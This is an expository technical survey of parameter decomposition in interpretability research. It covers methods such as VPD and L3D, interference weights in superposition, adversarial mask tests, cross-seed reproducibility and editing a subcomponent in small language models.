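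Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents. Finding them took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. After they deleted everything else in the decomposed matrices, the model's KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

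Turning the catch-all off permanently deletes at least 91% of the rank, but the remaining model matches the original only loosely on CSS. The KL divergence is 0.6, which is 13 times the figure for rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. One of the training losses also rewarded good results in this setting, with all subcomponents on and the catch-all off. The experiment gives a rough idea of how few directions CSS needs. It can't show how much of the catch-all is idle on all text, because the catch-all also contains most of what the model knows about other languages.

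A decomposition needs general text in its training data, because most of the weights are idle on a narrow set of inputs and nothing determines how to divide them up. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a 12-layer model with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". When they trained the decomposition only on these lines, the subcomponents gave the right completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text. When they included general text and the catch-all, deleting the subcomponents for either completion changed the predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

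Christensen and Smith ran into a related problem when they decomposed GPT-2 on two sentences about athletes. With so few inputs, training can give subcomponents computations that the original model doesn't use. For instance, a few subcomponents in the last layer can learn to simply produce the right word. The resulting decomposition needs very few subcomponents but doesn't explain the original model. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at each training step, so that a shortcut in one layer has to work alongside the original weights in others.

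The number of subcomponents also depends on the reference distribution. For the two Python lines, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model has 77 living subcomponents, but the same lines activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. If two subcomponents in the same matrix are always active together in fixed proportions on a narrow target, they can merge into one. They separate only when other inputs activate them independently.

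### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients rather than weights. The components its method (L3D) finds don't have to add up to the weights, so none is needed for weights that do nothing. For each input, L3D calculates how each weight would have to change to move the model's output towards or away from its output for another, randomly chosen input. It learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space, of which only a few should be enough to reconstruct this gradient for any pair of inputs.

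Each output has to be compared with a different one, because the divergence of an output from itself has a gradient of zero. Chrisman and colleagues considered using the output for another input, a uniform output, or the average of many outputs. All three seemed to give reasonable results in early trials on toy models, but the team preferred the output for another input as the least biased.

If changing the weights in some direction has no first-order effect on any output, every one of these gradients is zero along that direction, so the decomposition leaves it out. The gradients all lie in the space spanned by the rows of the Jacobian, which Matveev and colleagues used for their recovery rank, and L3D searches for sparsely used directions within that space.

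In a toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions, L3D found one direction in weight space for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between features that are active together, and expect less of it in larger networks. Moving the weights along one of the directions mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature, and moving far enough switched that feature off.

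L3D's directions describe changes to the weights, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary. They don't divide up the trained weights, so they can't show what fraction of a network's weight is idle. L3D also relies on gradients, which only measure the effects of small changes, so deleting a weight that L3D ignores may still change the network's output.

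## Telling weak mechanisms from interference and noise

Together, the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant still lower the language model's loss. They may be mechanisms too weak or too rare for VPD to mark as important. They may also be side effects of packing many computations into few dimensions, in which case they are neither mechanisms nor weights that do nothing.

### Interference between features that share dimensions

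Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, but only if few are active at a time. Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, since the cosine of 120° is −0.5. The two weights of −0.5 connect unrelated features because a plane can't contain three perpendicular directions. When x₂ = 1 and the other two features are inactive, the reading for the first feature is −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU would remove this error, but some readings don't pass through one.

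Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between a connection and the ideal one the network would have without superposition. The second counts any connection whose removal doesn't raise the loss.

In the simplest experiment, small networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and recovered them. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so deleting the smallest ones would not have separated the two kinds.

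Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They expanded the model into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can therefore only do harm, though other connections usually outweigh it.

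They measured how removing each of 7,765 randomly sampled virtual weights changed the loss. On average, 47.6% were helpful. The total harm from the harmful ones was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. For the connections from "IN", effects on the model's predictions varied in size by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the connections that matter and those that don't. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts that VPD finds.

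Superposition also limits how many weights a network can do without. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. For a million features, that is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million weights, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. A network close to this limit would have far fewer neurons than features, but hardly any of its weights could be removed.

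### Removing parts one at a time, together or at random

Suppose a decomposition marks some parts as unimportant for an input, but each still adds a little to one output. The table shows how much that output changes when we remove some of these parts.

| Contributions of the parts | One part removed | All removed | Each removed with probability ½ | Worst subset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of +0.01 and 500 of −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | about 0.16 | 5 |
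| One of +5 and one of −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 or 5 | 5 |
| 500 of +0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | about 2.5 | 5 |

The first row resembles interference, where many small terms cancel. The second row is a pair of large parts that cancel, and the third is a weak mechanism spread over many parts. If the output is the score of a token with a probability of 0.9, lowering the score by 0.16 reduces the probability to 0.88, and lowering it by 5 reduces the probability to 0.06.

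Removing everything at once is a weak test because it gives zero in the first two rows. Removing parts one at a time reveals the large cancelling pair but misses the weak mechanism. Random removal detects both, but it hardly disturbs the interference. In the first row, removing the worst subset changes the output more than 30 times as much as a typical random removal, and no practical number of random trials would find that subset.

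Trained networks do contain large parts that cancel each other. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model responds to line breaks, and its largest positive direct inputs come from the token's position in the text. But position also affects the feature through attention, and this contribution almost cancels the direct one (the slope of one against the other is −0.993). Their sum is nearly constant, so position has very little net effect on the feature. Removing either path alone would make the feature depend on position.

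Bushnaq and colleagues ran into the weakness of joint removal when they looked for the subcomponents that their language model uses to close an angle bracket after "< u, v". They searched for a small set that works with the others switched off and found 14 that predicted the bracket correctly. But the prediction failed completely when they switched some of the others back on in the most harmful combination. For a closely related prediction, after "< u", a search that guarded against such combinations kept 162 subcomponents.

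### Searching for the worst combination

VPD's search for harmful combinations starts from some setting of the masks on the unimportant subcomponents. It computes how changing each mask would affect the KL divergence from the original model, and moves every mask in the direction that increases the divergence. It then sets any mask that has left the allowed range to the nearest limit, and repeats. In the first row of the table, such a search would keep the 500 positive contributions and remove the 500 negative ones, or the reverse.

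Bushnaq and colleagues consider an unrestricted search too strict. If a network holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, which normally cancels out. A search that can choose a new mask for every input will always find one that stops the noise from cancelling. They therefore use one mask for a whole batch of text in their tests, so that the search has to find faults that affect many inputs.

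To see how much this restriction helps, suppose the signs of the 1,000 small contributions in the example above vary independently from one input to the next. The best mask for a single input moves the output by 5, but the best mask shared across 128 inputs moves it in the harmful direction by only about 0.35 on average, because a contribution that hurts on one input often helps on another. Sharing the mask doesn't weaken the search for a fault that has the same sign on every input.

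The next table gives the results for VPD's main decomposition, on a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks gave about 0.24 in a slightly easier test that masked only some of the matrices at a time. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 8, assuming the original model's entropy is close to its loss of 2.71. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model, which means it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

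These figures may mean that the decomposition is faulty. The strict requirement is partly meant to let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. The search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that badly break this rule.

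The figures may also mean that the test is too strict, even with a shared mask. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make. A researcher erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology, and that set is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input. They also accept that inactive circuits contribute slightly to the output. They call a description that leaves out these circuits "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", and it is much shorter. Even so, they suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

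Noise can't easily explain all of the damage from the shared mask, since the same mask had to do harm on 128 passages. The training run gives some further evidence. Each position in the batch has its own mask, which carries over to the next batch of text and gets three small updates per step, so most of a mask's setting comes from earlier text. These masks still produced a KL divergence of 0.57 at the end of training, compared with 0.24 for random masks under the same conditions. Some of the harm therefore seems to carry over from one text to another, which would not happen with noise specific to one input. However, thousands of small coordinated updates could explain part of the difference.

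A more direct test would be to apply the mask found on one batch to new text. A systematic fault would do similar damage there, while a mask fitted to noise would have little more effect than a random one.

Training against harmful masks clearly helps, though it doesn't solve the problem. In a control run without this adversarial loss, the decomposition did much worse when most of each unimportant subcomponent was removed.

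### Repeating the decomposition

If the subcomponents are real parts of the network, another run of VPD on the same network should find them again. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model with five random seeds. For each direction from one run, they found the most similar direction in another and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which replace a feed-forward layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

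| What they compared | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD input directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | – |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | – |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is only about 0.25.

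Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these results, because networks have so much degeneracy that there may be many equally good decompositions instead of one correct one. Individual subcomponents may also not need to match across runs to show how much weight is idle. Two runs could divide the same plane into different pairs of directions, and both would still show that everything outside the plane is unused. Comparing the spaces that each run's living subcomponents span would test this. The query matrix of layer 1 would be an easy place to start because it has only 15 living subcomponents.

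The number of living subcomponents is more stable. It hardly changed across the four runs with different numbers of subcomponents available, and neither did the number active per input or the reconstruction error. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of living units grew almost in proportion to the number provided, because larger transcoders divide broad features into narrower ones.

If such splitting occurred in VPD, a subcomponent from a small run should have more than one close match in a larger run. Only 2.7% of subcomponents from the smallest run had more than one match in the largest run with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 57% for transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 units. However, the 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because even the best match between two VPD runs is often below 0.5, and a subcomponent without one close match can't be counted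 as split.

All four runs used the same penalties, so a stable count also doesn't rule out that VPD leaves out weak mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty on causal importance as one of the most sensitive settings. The number of living subcomponents would presumably fall as this penalty increased.

### Editing one part

Researchers can also check that a subcomponent is a separate mechanism by changing it and seeing what else changes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one feed-forward matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They edited one of these, keeping its input direction but replacing its output direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

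They compared this edit with low-rank changes (LoRA) trained for the same purpose. After training on only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers call the test preliminary and say the case they picked was favourable because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons.

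Interference limits such edits. On any token with activations x, the edited subcomponent adds its new output direction multiplied by vᵀx, where v is the input direction. If v overlaps slightly with unrelated features, vᵀx is rarely exactly zero, so a strong edit pushes the network's output at many other tokens slightly towards "o". The original subcomponent had similar small effects on those tokens, but training had adapted the rest of the network to them.

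The test therefore shows that one subcomponent is fairly well separated from the rest of the model. It provides little evidence about the thousands of others, and none about whether the dead ones do nothing.

### Do circuits in superposition add up?

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights of a network's mechanisms add up to the weights of the network. Olah and colleagues doubt that this always holds in superposition. Suppose a network must double each of two features that are never active together. It can store them in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the mechanisms would add up to 4. Olah and colleagues suspect that shared weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum.

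The shared weight could be treated as a single mechanism that both features need, though Olah and colleagues find this less natural when features share only some of their weights. In some theoretical constructions, however, the circuits' weights do add up. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. But groups of eight circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix, so without its penalty on frequent use, VPD would have no reason to separate them.

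Testing whether decomposition can separate mechanisms in superposition requires a trained network that is known to compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues proposed one in their 2025 work on APD. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which are non-zero at a time. Computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it shared neurons between inputs.

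Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace this advantage to an unintended effect of the network's design. Braun and colleagues' network represents each input as a random direction in 1,000 dimensions and has a residual connection that copies the input straight to the output. Two of these directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for all the others. The neurons must correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. Training this network is equivalent to training one without the residual connection on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs.

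When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss went straight back to 0.0833. The neurons also worked mostly in the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the mixing and probably doesn't compute in superposition, though they couldn't fully explain how it works. A decomposition method's success on this network is therefore weak evidence that it can handle superposition.

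Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the test. Heimersheim had also worked on both the original network and the critique. The pair removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network could have an error of 1 on half the outputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.7 on every output. The mean squared errors are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but the mean fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24. The new loss therefore strongly favours computing all the outputs roughly over computing half of them perfectly.

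The network still learned half the inputs and ignored the rest with the squared error, but with the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 26 to 28 times lower than that of solutions without superposition. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was in 10 to 12 of these sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input onto another input's neurons, the network's largest output was always the one for the second input.

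The network's outputs are systematically too small, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute to interference. An active input leaks into other inputs' outputs through shared neurons, and shrinking all outputs reduces the leakage.

About 11% of the weights between the inputs and the neurons are large, averaging 0.34, and the rest are slightly negative, averaging −0.02. Knowing which weights are large, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network with three numbers: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output matrix. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. They plan to test APD and SPD on the trained network, where they can compare the parts each method finds with a mechanism they already know. Setting the small negative weights to zero would show whether they help the computation.
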